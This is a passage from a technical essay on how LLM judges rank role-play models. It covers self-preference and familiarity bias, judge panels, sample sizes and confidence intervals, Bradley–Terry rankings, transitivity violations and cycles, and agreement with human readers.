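| Doubao | 7.89 | 8.42 | 7.56 | 7.43 |

Doubao ranked itself last, and Gemini ranked GPT-5-Chat above itself. The only sign of possible self-preference is that GPT-4o-mini scored itself 0.06 points above Gemini, while the other three judges put Gemini ahead by 0.16 to 0.59. When the models played their characters with a shorter prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored Gemini slightly higher than itself. These scores would probably have revealed a strong self-preference, but differences in how the judges use the scale could hide a small one. The judges also scored each model separately, and style might matter more in a direct comparison.

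### Familiar text

A model can prefer its own work without recognizing it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offer a simpler explanation based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Low-perplexity text is text the model would be likely to produce itself. They found that judges rated such text more highly than humans did, whether or not the judge had written it.

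A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge's preference for familiar text would look like self-preference. That preference would also benefit models that had similar training data or had learned from the judge's outputs, so excluding the judge from the contest wouldn't remove the bias.

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't compete in the published CharacterArena matrices, so it never judges its own role-play in them. But it writes the scenarios and judges how other models continue them. Even when both models start from the same scenario, DeepSeek-R1 may rate a continuation in a style like its own as natural and a more original one as out of place. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's stories would have the clearest advantage.

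The comparisons between CPO and GRPO are less exposed to this problem because the two versions were trained so similarly. Commercial models differ much more in style, but familiarity alone seems unlikely to explain Claude's perfect record against Doubao.

DeepSeek-R1's own role-play got mixed scores in tests by Ye and colleagues. It scored 2.95 on CharacterEval, lower than every other model they tested, and 3.77 on CharacterBench, higher than all the small models they trained. A model that role-plays poorly can still judge role-play well, but these scores give little reason to treat DeepSeek-R1's style as the standard.

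Because DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, evaluators could measure each transcript's perplexity under the model. If transcripts with lower perplexity won more often than human readers thought they should, familiarity would be a likely cause. A simpler precaution would be to have people or several models write the scenarios.

### Panels of judges

Several judges from different model families can vote on each comparison, so that no single model's preferences decide the result. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of three smaller models agreed with humans better than one large judge. The panel also showed less bias towards the judges' own families and cost less than a seventh as much.

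Voting works best when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each choose wrongly on 25% of pairs, the majority is wrong on about 16% when their errors are independent, but still on 25% when they all make the same errors. Asking one model three times, as one of Soumik's strategies does, can reduce random variation but doesn't remove that model's preferences.

A varied panel of judges can still share a bias. Four of Soumik's five judges clearly favour Markdown, so any three of the five include at least two that do, and those two can outvote the third. A panel of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama would probably weaken the preference for length, because only Llama showed a clear one, but would still favour Markdown. Judges that discuss their verdicts may also influence one another. Soumik cites Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that adding perspectives can amplify some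 biases.

Agreement within a panel of judges is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Three of the four judges in *AdaMARP* ranked the commercial models in the same order, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's biases. But the judges could still share a bias toward vivid description that many users find tiring.

A panel for CharacterArena would need careful selection. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct would be a poor choice for judging CPO, because it was the reward model and CPO was trained to score well with it. It is also related to the Qwen models being compared. GPT-4o could not judge comparisons that include GPT-4o. But if different judges were excluded from different comparisons, the cells of the matrix would come from different panels and would no longer be comparable. Using three judges unrelated to any of the models being compared would avoid this, but each comparison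 would need three calls instead of one.

Each judge's votes are worth publishing along with the majority verdict. Two models can have an overall win rate near 50% even when one judge favours the first in 80% of scenes and another favours the second just as often. In that case the models probably differ in style, which the overall win rate would not show.

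## From a table of win rates to a ranking

Even an unbiased judge could rank two models wrongly, because a win rate depends partly on which scenes the evaluators happen to draw. Ranking a whole table of models also requires assuming that one number can describe how good each model is.

### How much 50 comparisons can show

Suppose one model wins 30 of 50 comparisons against another, with no ties. Its win rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The true win rate is the one the model would have over an endless supply of similar scenes, and intervals calculated this way contain it in about 95% of experiments. This interval includes 50%, so the two models may be equally good.

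With 50 comparisons, a model needs at least 32 wins (64%) before the interval excludes 50%. Two equally good models produce a result at least that lopsided 6% or 7% of the time. Five equally good models form ten pairs, so the chance that at least one pair will appear to have a clear winner is about even.

Small leads take far more data to detect than large ones. An evaluator needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and with 50 comparisons the chance is about one in eight. A true win rate of 60% takes about 190 comparisons and 70% takes about 47, so CharacterArena's 50 scenes can reliably detect only large differences. CPO's 58% win rate against GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B is not clearly different from 50%, but its two results of 68% are. Across the three contests, CPO won 97 of 150 comparisons, or 65%, with an interval of 57% to 72%.

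These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, but conversations that share a character are not. Suppose the 50 scenes consist of ten characters with five scenes each. A model that has found a good voice for Sun Wukong may win all five of his scenes, which are then closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The usual correction is:

effective number of comparisons = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

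Here *n* is the number of comparisons, *m* is the number of scenes per character and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same character. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 50 comparisons give as much information as about 23 independent ones, and the interval around 60% widens to about 40% to 77%. This correlation should have little effect in CharacterArena, which draws from 294 characters, so few scenes in a contest share a character. *AdaMARP* has 100 scenarios, five per topic, and a correlation of 0.1 within topics would make them equivalent to about 71 independent scenarios.

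An evaluator who doesn't know *ρ* can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results and measures how much the win rate varies. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for LLM-judge benchmarks, resamples the instructions 1,000 times to estimate how precisely it has measured a judge's agreement with people. For role-play, the evaluator should resample whole characters with all their scenes, because resampling single conversations would ignore the correlation.

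Rerunning the judge on the same conversations doesn't replace collecting new ones. If a judge gives 20 verdicts on each of the 50 pairs, treating all 1,000 as independent would shrink the interval around 60% to between 57% and 63%, which is too narrow because the verdicts come from only 50 scenes. Reruns do help when the judge is noisy. Suppose it picks model A 80% of the time in two thirds of the scenes and 20% of the time in the rest. With 50 scenes, one verdict per scene gives a standard error of 6.9 points. Unlimited reruns would reduce it to 4.0 points, the same as using 150 scenes with one verdict each.

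### One strength number per model

Without the order term that Cai and colleagues add to it, the Bradley–Terry model turns two models' strengths directly into a win rate:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B. Equal strengths give a win rate of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences in strength affect the win rate, so the evaluator can set any one model's strength to 0. A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

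Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale. One unit of Bradley–Terry strength equals 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

The traditional Elo system updates the ratings after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games and recent ones count most. This suits chess players, whose ability changes, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes. Chatbot Arena first used Elo, then switched to Bradley–Terry strengths, which Chiang and colleagues consider better for statistical estimation.

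Chiang and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for each strength. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. The intervals remain valid in large samples even if the formula is wrong, but then the strengths depend on which models are compared most often. Because Chatbot Arena arranges more contests between some pairs than others, they reweight the votes as if every pair had been compared equally often.

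### Testing the formula on a published matrix

Readers can check the formula's predictions by hand, because the odds multiply. In the CharacterArena matrix that *AdaMARP* published for Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's new model beats the original Qwen model, called Base, 94% of the time, or at odds of about 15.7 to 1. Base beats Crab 88% of the time, or about 7.3 to 1. According to the formula, the new model should therefore beat Crab at odds of about 115 to 1, or 99% of the time, but its win rate in the matrix is 84%, or about 5 to 1.

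Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. With 100 scenarios, the true win rates behind the observed 94% and 88% could plausibly be as low as 87% and 80%, but even these predict a win rate of about 97% against Crab. The upper end of the interval around the observed 84% is 90%.

This calculation uses only two of the other results, so a fairer test fits the five strengths to all ten pairs at once:

| Pair | Published win rate | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
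|---|---|---|
| New model over Base | 94% | 86% |
| New model over CoSER | 99% | 95% |
| New model over Crab | 84% | 97% |
| New model over BeyondDialogue | 100% | 98% |
| Base over CoSER | 77% | 77% |
| Base over Crab | 88% | 85% |
| Base over BeyondDialogue | 93% | 89% |
| CoSER over Crab | 65% | 62% |
| CoSER over BeyondDialogue | 72% | 71% |
| Crab over BeyondDialogue | 52% | 59% |

The fit is good for most pairs, but it puts the new model's win rate against Crab at 97%, which is 13 points too high. If 97% were the true rate, the chance of winning 84 or fewer out of 100 independent scenes would be less than one in a million. The fit also understates the new model's win rate over Base by 8 points, because a single strength has to account for both the easy win over Base and the harder one over Crab.

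Crab's sparser format may have contributed to the result. If so, the effect isn't general, because the new model beats Crab 98% of the time when both are built on Llama.

### Weak and strong transitivity

The matrix still gives a clear order: the new model, Base, CoSER, Crab and BeyondDialogue. Each model beats all those below it more than half the time. The win rates therefore satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. Crab's 52% win rate against BeyondDialogue is too close to 50% to settle which ranks higher, but the order would still be consistent if those two swapped places.

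Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the margins. A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C, since C should be an easier opponent than B. The new model beats CoSER 99% of the time and CoSER beats Crab 65% of the time, so the new model should beat Crab at least 99% of the time. It beats Crab 84% of the time, which is 15 points lower, or about four standard errors.

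This failure of strong transitivity rules out more than the Bradley–Terry formula. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that strong transitivity holds in any model where each item has one score and the judge's choice depends on the scores plus independent noise with the same distribution for every item. A constant preference for the first or second slot can't explain the failure either. Cai and colleagues show that averaging over both orders generally breaks the Bradley–Terry formula when the judge has such a preference. But the averaged win rate still rises with the difference in strength, so strong transitivity still holds.

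Smaller violations may be due to chance. Ye and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats Doubao 100% of the time and Doubao beats GPT-4o 84% of the time, while Claude beats GPT-4o 96% of the time. That breaks strong transitivity, but only by two conversations out of 50.

The odd results for Qwen2.5-14B are less clear. CPO beats GRPO 68% of the time and GRPO beats SFT 66% of the time, so Bradley–Terry predicts that CPO will beat SFT about 80% of the time. The observed rate is 54%. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be notable in a single planned test, but the published matrices contain many sets of three models, and one of them could easily be this far off by chance. Strong transitivity requires only that CPO beat SFT at least 68% of the time, and the observed rate is about 1.5 standard errors below that.

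### How a consistent judge can go in a circle

A cycle breaks even weak transitivity: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen without any noise. Suppose a judge compares three versions of Sun Wukong on three criteria and picks whichever version is better on at least two:

| | Plot | Fidelity to the character | Response to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Best | Middle | Worst |
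| Model B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Model C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Model A beats B on plot and fidelity, B beats C on plot and response to the user, and C beats A on fidelity and response to the user. If this holds in every scene, and the judge picks the model that is better on two of the three qualities, all three win rates are 100%. Adding more scenes or swapping the order of the transcripts won't change them. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the models equal strengths and predicts 50% for each pair, which is 50 percentage points off every time.

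The same table produces a cycle even if the judge uses only one criterion in each scene. Suppose plot decides a third of the scenes, fidelity another third, and response to the user the rest. The judge's order is then consistent within each scene, but across all the scenes A beats B two thirds of the time, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Elections can produce the same paradox, which Ramon Llull described in the thirteenth century and Condorcet later formalized.

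If a judge scored each criterion and added up the scores the same way every time, each version would have a single total, so the judge couldn't produce a cycle within a scene. CharacterArena's criteria have no weights, so a judge could follow its prompt with or without adding up scores this way.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in language models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, without using an LLM judge. It compared each pair of models on three measures at a time and preferred the model that did better on most of them. The measures included accuracy, running time and length of output. It found that cycles were widespread when accuracy and efficiency were combined. However, it searched every set of three measures drawn from six, and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle. The result shows that cycles are easy to find in such data, but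 not how often one would affect a particular ranking.

### Cycles from noise and cycles from mixed criteria

Chance can also produce cycles. If three models are equally good, each of the three contests between them is a coin flip. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. A judge that chooses at random will likewise produce a cycle on 25% of the sets of three outputs it compares.

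Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often two judges did this on the general instructions in AlpacaEval. For each instruction, the judge compared answers from three models, always in both orders. These are the shares of instructions on which its preferences were not transitive:

| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
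|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best model clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the 25% rate expected from coin flips, and for over 96% of the instructions, at least one of its three comparisons depended on the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer cycles, especially when the models differed clearly. But it still produced some on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the answers were swapped. Position bias can't explain those cycles, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge's criteria shift from one comparison to the next. They can't rule out other causes, since a verdict that stays the same after one swap may still be a close call.

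Several of CharacterArena's design choices made cycles more common in these tests. GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when it judged each pair in one random order instead of both orders, when it could declare a tie, and when it reasoned before giving its verdict. Reasoning did reduce its position bias, though. A checklist, which CharacterArena also uses, slightly reduced the number of cycles. Both judges in these tests are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests with DeepSeek-R1 on role-play.

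Cycle rates for other judges vary. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Even when the average rate is low, many inputs can have at least one cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar found average violation rates between 0.8% and 4.1% on text summaries, yet 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries of one document form 56 sets of three. If cycles occurred independently, a 1% cycle rate would therefore put a cycle in about 43% of documents.

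Ties can create a related contradiction, in which a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. *TrustJudge*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, counts these cases separately from cycles. They aren't necessarily errors, because two differences that are each too small to detect can add up to one large enough to detect.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested 13 judges, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 650 questions with six answers each. Comparing every pair of answers in both orders takes 30 verdicts per question. The paper counts how many of the 30 would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For DeepSeek-R1, the average was 1.8 when six different models wrote the answers and 6.4 when one model wrote all six.

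Most of these changes are needed because verdicts depend on the order of the answers, not because of cycles. When the two orders give opposite verdicts, at least one verdict has to change, and this accounts for about 1.7 of the 1.8 and 5.9 of the 6.4. The remaining 0.4 on the harder questions must come from other contradictions, such as cycles. That figure may understate them, because a pair with opposite verdicts can be counted whichever way fits the ranking. For twenty graduate students judging a sample of the harder questions, the remainder was about 1.5. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so much of that may be disagreement between them.

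In the paper, a judge also wrote a rubric for each question and applied it to all the pairs. With the rubrics, the number of changes needed fell by 11%, and verdicts depended on order 16% less often. This suggests that shifting criteria cause some of the inconsistency, though the rubrics may have mostly reduced order effects rather than cycles. A CharacterArena judge could do the same by setting its priorities for each scene before reading any transcripts.

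Chawla and colleagues separated noise from mixed criteria more directly. They had seven open models repeatedly compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, then simulated how many violations of strong transitivity a single ranking plus noise would produce. The models produced significantly more violations in nearly every case, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

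A mixture of several consistent orders often predicted the choices better than a single order. Five of the seven models needed more than one order for jokes, the task closest to judging role-play. But some also needed several for city populations, where only one order is correct, so a model that needs more than one may be switching between rough ways of guessing rather than holding several sets of values. The items compared were short, so the results don't show how often DeepSeek-R1 changes its priorities between two long conversations.

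### Counting cycles in a matrix

Readers can count the cycles in a win-rate matrix without checking every set of three. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula:

number of cycles = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ÷ 6 − sum of *s*(*s* − 1) ÷ 2 over all models

Here *n* is the number of models and *s* is the number of opponents a model beats more than half the time. The models in *AdaMARP*'s matrix beat 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 opponents. There are 10 sets of three models, and the sum is 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 10, so there are no cycles. In the Sun Wukong example, each model beats one opponent, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 cycle.

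A matrix without cycles can still be unreliable. If a judge put the models in a random order at the start of each run and answered every comparison accordingly, it would never produce a cycle, but its ranking would change at random from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measure how similar the rankings from separate runs are. In their tests, which involved prioritizing homeless people for housing services and patients for emergency care, a Llama model had the fewest cycles, while a Qwen model produced the most stable rankings.

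### Why the baseline can change the ranking

If strong transitivity holds, a ranking against one baseline doesn't depend on the baseline, apart from noise and ties. A stronger model does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. When strong transitivity fails, the choice of baseline can decide the order, as the same matrix illustrates:

| Baseline | Order of the other four models, with their win rates |
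|---|---|
| Base | New model 94%, CoSER 23%, Crab 12%, BeyondDialogue 7% |
| BeyondDialogue | New model 100%, Base 93%, CoSER 72%, Crab 52% |
| CoSER | New model 99%, Base 77%, Crab 35%, BeyondDialogue 28% |
| Crab | Base 88%, new model 84%, CoSER 65%, BeyondDialogue 48% |
| New model | Crab 16%, Base 6%, CoSER 1%, BeyondDialogue 0% |

With Crab as the baseline, Base (88%) ranks above the new model (84%), although it loses to the new model 94% of the time. The difference is within sampling error, but those two figures alone give a reader no reason to think that the new model is far better. With the new model as the baseline, Crab rises from near the bottom to the top, 15 points ahead of CoSER, even though CoSER beats Crab head to head.

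A baseline that is much stronger or weaker than the other models also makes it hard to tell those models apart. CoSER and BeyondDialogue win 1% and 0% of their comparisons against the new model, although CoSER wins 72% of its direct comparisons with BeyondDialogue.

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in every list, and on average only 61% had the same rank in any two lists. These figures overstate the disagreement, because they count a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a large move, and sampling error alone would cause some swaps. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, the full matrix of win rates had no cycles among the 20 models. The cycles on individual instructions mostly cancelled out, leaving margins that were inconsistent with one another. For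 example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so Bradley–Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 68% of the time. The observed figure was 72%, a difference that could be chance even with 805 instructions.

### What a full matrix adds

A round-robin design, in which every model meets every other, avoids dependence on a single baseline. Xu and colleagues compared both designs with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same 20 models by human votes. They report Kendall correlations, which translate into the number of pairs that each method puts in a different order from the human ranking:

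| | Raw verdicts | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 35 of 190 pairs | 17 of 190 pairs |
| Round robin with Bradley–Terry | 30 of 190 pairs | 13 of 190 pairs |

The round robin is better in both columns, but only by four or five pairs, and an improvement that small is uncertain with only 20 models. Adjusting for length removes 17 or 18 pairs. Lushtaku and colleagues also compared judges' rankings of 20 models with human rankings. One of their best judges had a rank correlation of 0.72, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.91, although their models were closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

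Xu and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to add a model to an existing ranking. The new model first faces one near the middle, then a stronger one if it wins or a weaker one if it loses. This binary search places a model among 20 others in about 5 contests instead of 20, and the final rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full round robin. The method saves money when the aim is a ranking, but it might skip a contest like the one between the new model and Crab.

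In a complete round robin with the same number of scenes for each pair, Bradley–Terry ranks the models in the same order as their average win rates. For matrices like those in CharacterArena, it therefore adds a scale and a way to calculate uncertainty but does not change the ranking. It is needed when some pairs have no scenes or more scenes than others, because average win rates would favor models with weaker opponents.

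Bradley–Terry strengths, like plain averages, depend on which models take part. CoSER ranks above Crab in *AdaMARP*'s matrix, with an average win rate of 40% to Crab's 29%. If four more models with the same results as the new model joined, Crab would move ahead, because Crab wins 16% of the time against such opponents and CoSER wins 1%. Developers who submit several versions of one model to a leaderboard could unintentionally change the order of their rivals. Readers with the full matrix can recalculate the ranking without the near-duplicates. If the evaluators also publish the verdict and character for each scene, readers can bootstrap the results and check whether a surprising win rate comes from a few characters or from the whole set.

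## Agreement with human readers

A judge can rank models consistently but in a different order from the people who would use them. Comparing a judge with human readers involves three separate questions: whether they pick the same conversation from a single pair, whether they put the models in the same order, and whether they find the same margin between them.

A judge that ranks two models in the same order as people may still get the win rate wrong or disagree with people on individual scenes. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 scenes. A judge that picks A in 95 scenes ranks the models correctly but greatly exaggerates A's lead. Another judge that picks A in 60 scenes matches the human win rate, but it could agree with people on only 20 scenes if it picked A in all 40 scenes where they preferred B and in just 20 of the 60 where they preferred A.

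### Single pairs

To check CharacterArena's judge, Ye and colleagues collected 200 pairs of conversations, each pairing two conversations based on the same scenario. Five people independently labelled each pair, and the majority verdict became the reference label. Three LLM judges labelled the same pairs. Where all five people agreed, DeepSeek-R1 matched them 73.9% of the time. All three judges did worse as human agreement fell, so DeepSeek-R1's accuracy over all 200 pairs must have been lower than 73.9%. CharacterArena uses DeepSeek-R1 because it matched people better than the other two judges.

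Ye and colleagues don't give a chance level for this test or explain how they treated ties. If every label named a winner, chance agreement would be 50%, and 73.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.48. If A, B and tie were equally common, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa about 0.61. Five people are unlikely to all agree on a tie very often, so the lower kappa is probably closer.

The result is also imprecise. If 92 of the 200 pairs had unanimous labels, for example, 68 correct verdicts would give 73.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 82%. Choosing the best of three judges on the same pairs used to measure its accuracy also tends to overstate its accuracy slightly.

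Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do, because no verdict can match all readers when they disagree. In the separate comparison of models, the three graduate students' kappa was only 0.473. That would mean any two of them agreed on about 74% of pairs if they had chosen A and B equally often and never declared a tie, or about 65% if A, B and tie had been equally common.

But this limit doesn't explain the errors on unanimous pairs. A judge could have agreed with every reader there, and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with them about a quarter of the time. A simple model assumes that one conversation in each pair is better and that every reader spots it with the same probability. For two readers to agree 74% of the time, that probability has to be about 84%, so a sixth reader would match a unanimous label about 84% of the time. If some pairs are easier than others, the unanimous ones will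 mostly be easy, and the sixth reader should do even better. The estimate is rough because the kappa comes from different conversations, but it suggests that DeepSeek-R1 is less reliable than one more student would be.

If the judge's errors fall at random, they pull every win rate towards 50%. A model that people prefer in 60% of scenes would win only about 55% of them with a judge that is right 73.9% of the time. Detecting that lead would take about 850 scenes, instead of 190 with a judge that made no errors.

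Random errors at this rate would also cap every model's win rate at about 74%. CharacterArena's published win rates go up to 100%, so the judge can't be making random errors this often in every contest. It is probably much more accurate when one model is clearly better. The 73.9% agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of conversations that people labelled.

### Agreement on particular qualities

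*EvolvingWorld*, from July 2026, compares its LLM judge with human readers on separate qualities. The framework simulates stories from classic novels, and the judge gives a separate score for each of 20 metrics. For the human check, native English speakers read two models' simulations from the same point in a book and chose the better one, or declared a tie, on each of ten dimensions, such as character consistency, interaction quality and scene planning. They could note scores out of 100, but only to help them choose.

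This design tests whether people also prefer the simulation with the higher score, but not whether a score of 80 means the same to the judge and to a reader. Unlike CharacterArena's check, it can show where a judge disagrees with people. A judge might agree well with people on whether Sun Wukong stays in character but poorly on whether the scene moves forward, and a single overall verdict would hide the difference.

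The annotators used the same detailed criteria as the judge. They were also told not to prefer longer outputs and to value faithfulness to the original book's style. High agreement under these conditions means the judge applies the criteria much as a careful reader would. A reader who hasn't seen the criteria might still enjoy the story the judge rejected more.

*PersonaEval* (2025) tests a judge's more basic ability to tell which character is speaking. A judge that can't distinguish Sun Wukong's lines from another character's has little basis for deciding who plays him better. CharacterArena's transcripts label the speakers, so its judge doesn't need this ability to follow the conversation, but it needs a similar one to notice when Sun Wukong starts to sound like someone else. Failing such a test would be a good reason to distrust a judge's verdicts on fidelity, though passing it wouldn't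 show that the judge shares people's taste in stories.

### Why the judge's margins are larger

*AdaMARP* gives the clearest comparison of margins. In its CharacterArena test, the language model judge preferred the trained model to the original Qwen model in 94% of 100 scenes. Three people comparing the same two models preferred the trained one 80.33% of the time on average. If each person judged 100 pairs, the reported average and variance fit individual win rates of 77%, 81% and 83%. In that case, even the person who most favoured the trained model was 11 points below the judge. The gap between 80% and 94% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

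Random errors by the judge would have made its margin smaller than the human one. If people prefer the trained model in a share *h* of scenes and the judge matches them with probability *a*, whichever model they prefer, then:

judge's win rate = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose people prefer the trained model 80% of the time (*h*) and the judge agrees with them 73.9% of the time (*a*), whichever model they prefer. The judge's win rate for the trained model would then be about 64%. Even a judge that always agreed with people would give only 80%, the highest rate any value of *a* allows. The win rate can reach 94% only if the judge's disagreements with people favour the trained model.

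The totals also limit how often the judge and a typical reader could have agreed. In 100 scenes, the reader picks the trained model about 80 times and the original 20 times, while the judge picks the original only 6 times. These are the two extremes:

| Scenes out of 100 | Most agreement possible | Least agreement possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the trained model | 80 | 74 |
| Only the reader picks the trained model | 0 | 6 |
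| Only the judge picks the trained model | 14 | 20 |
| Both pick the original model | 6 | 0 |
| Total agreement | 86 | 74 |

In both cases, most or all of the disagreements favour the trained model. The judge agrees with the reader on 74% to 86% of scenes. That would be respectable in a test of single pairs, but here a judge that always picked the trained model would score 80%. When one model wins most of the comparisons, an accuracy figure means little without that baseline.

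The disagreements may be lopsided because the judge prefers the trained model's style, such as its richer description, more strongly than people do. Another possible cause is that the people and the judge answered different questions. The people read the judge's guidelines but then decided which model better portrayed the main character, which is only a secondary criterion for CharacterArena's judge. A reader could think the original model played the main character better and still find the trained model's story more exciting.

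The 64% calculation also uses an accuracy figure from Ye and colleagues, who measured DeepSeek-R1 on different conversations. *AdaMARP* doesn't name its judge, which may have been another model with a different error rate. That would change the 64% but not the argument, because no rate of random error can raise 80% to 94%.

### Noise among the human readers

The graduate students in Ye and colleagues' study preferred CPO to both SFT and GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, as the judge did, but their win rates for CPO were again lower than the judge's 75% and 58%. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to the students' moderate agreement with one another.

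Noisy readers produce smaller margins. Suppose the trained model in *AdaMARP* gives the better conversation in 94% of scenes, and each reader spots the better one 84% of the time, the figure implied by the students' kappa. The readers would then prefer the trained model in 0.94 × 0.84 + 0.06 × 0.16, or about 80%, of scenes. The human evaluation found almost exactly this rate, so noise of this size could account for the entire gap.

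This explanation requires the judge to make almost no random errors of its own. With a judge that was right only 73.9% of the time, the same 94% would become about 71%. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on unanimous pairs therefore count against the explanation, although a judge may do much better when the two models are as far apart as these. The match with 80% is also partly luck, because the 84% comes from other readers and other conversations.

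Taking the majority verdict of the three readers in each scene would help to show whether the gap comes from human noise of this kind or from the judge. If it comes from noise, the trained model's win rate should rise to about 88%. If the readers mostly agreed with one another, the win rate would stay near 80%, and the judge would be the more likely source of the gap. *AdaMARP* instead averages the three individual win rates, which leaves the noise in.

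Ties may explain part of the difference that Ye and colleagues found. The students could declare a tie, and the paper reports ties separately from wins, which lowers CPO's win rate. The judge seems to have declared few ties, so its win rates for CPO would be higher than the students' even if both favoured CPO equally.

Changing the judge can also change the margins while leaving the order almost intact. *EvolvingWorld* had both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 13 models on planning scenes and keeping track of the fictional world. The two judges ranked the models identically except for one swap between neighbours, but the best model led the worst by 41.5 points out of 100 with Claude as the judge and by 25.9 with Gemini. These are scores rather than win rates, and the gap may be smaller with Gemini simply because it uses less of the scale.

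### Do judges and people rank models the same way?

CharacterArena's human comparisons cover too few models to test a whole ranking. *RP-Bench*, an undated community benchmark, has human votes and LLM ratings for 20 models. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rates each multi-turn session out of 5.

The human votes come in two sets. In the first, 338 people cast 2,013 votes comparing single replies, of which 1,857 remained after suspicious ones were removed. In the second, 116 people cast 434 votes on complete 12-turn conversations, based on 20 scenarios designed to provoke failures. A Bradley–Terry model turns each set into a ranking.

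The benchmark compares the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Only 11 of the 20 models have ratings from both sets of votes, so the last row repeats the calculation for those 11, using the leaderboard's figures:

| | Votes on single replies | Votes on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of votes | 1,857 | 434 |
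| Models in the comparison | 11 | 20 |
| Correlation with the judge's ratings | −0.14 | 0.495 |
| Correlation for the 11 shared models | −0.14 | 0.60 |

The leaderboard presents the first column as evidence that LLM judges disagree with humans. It also suggests that votes on single replies measure immediate engagement, while votes on whole conversations measure sustained role-play.

The human task better explains the difference than the judge does, because the judge's ratings are the same in both columns and always describe whole sessions. In the first column, those ratings are compared with votes from people who read only one reply, and someone may like an opening line from a model that repeats itself ten turns later. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference either, since it remains when both columns cover the same 11 models.

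The votes on single replies also barely separate the models. The highest and lowest of the 11 are only 62 rating points apart, so people would prefer the top model to the bottom one about 59% of the time. The 95% interval for a single model is about 260 points wide. The human ranking is so uncertain that even an excellent judge could fail to match it.

But more changed than the length of what people read. Different people may have voted, and scenarios designed to provoke failures could favour models that reliably follow rules. With only 11 models, the difference between −0.14 and 0.60 could also be due to chance. The interval around −0.14 runs from about −0.68 to 0.50.

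### How much the 0.495 shows

A correlation of 0.495 across 20 models is moderate, and its interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. It depends heavily on three models. The judge gives its highest ratings to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for third. People who read whole conversations rank them first, second and sixth. Among the other 17 models, the correlation falls to about 0.22.

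People also rated the Claude models highly, which weakens the suspicion that the judge, itself a Claude model, rates them highly out of self-preference. The weaker correlation among the other models is more worrying. The judge ranks GLM 5.1 sixth, while people rank it nineteenth. It ranks Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite thirteenth, while people rank it fourth.

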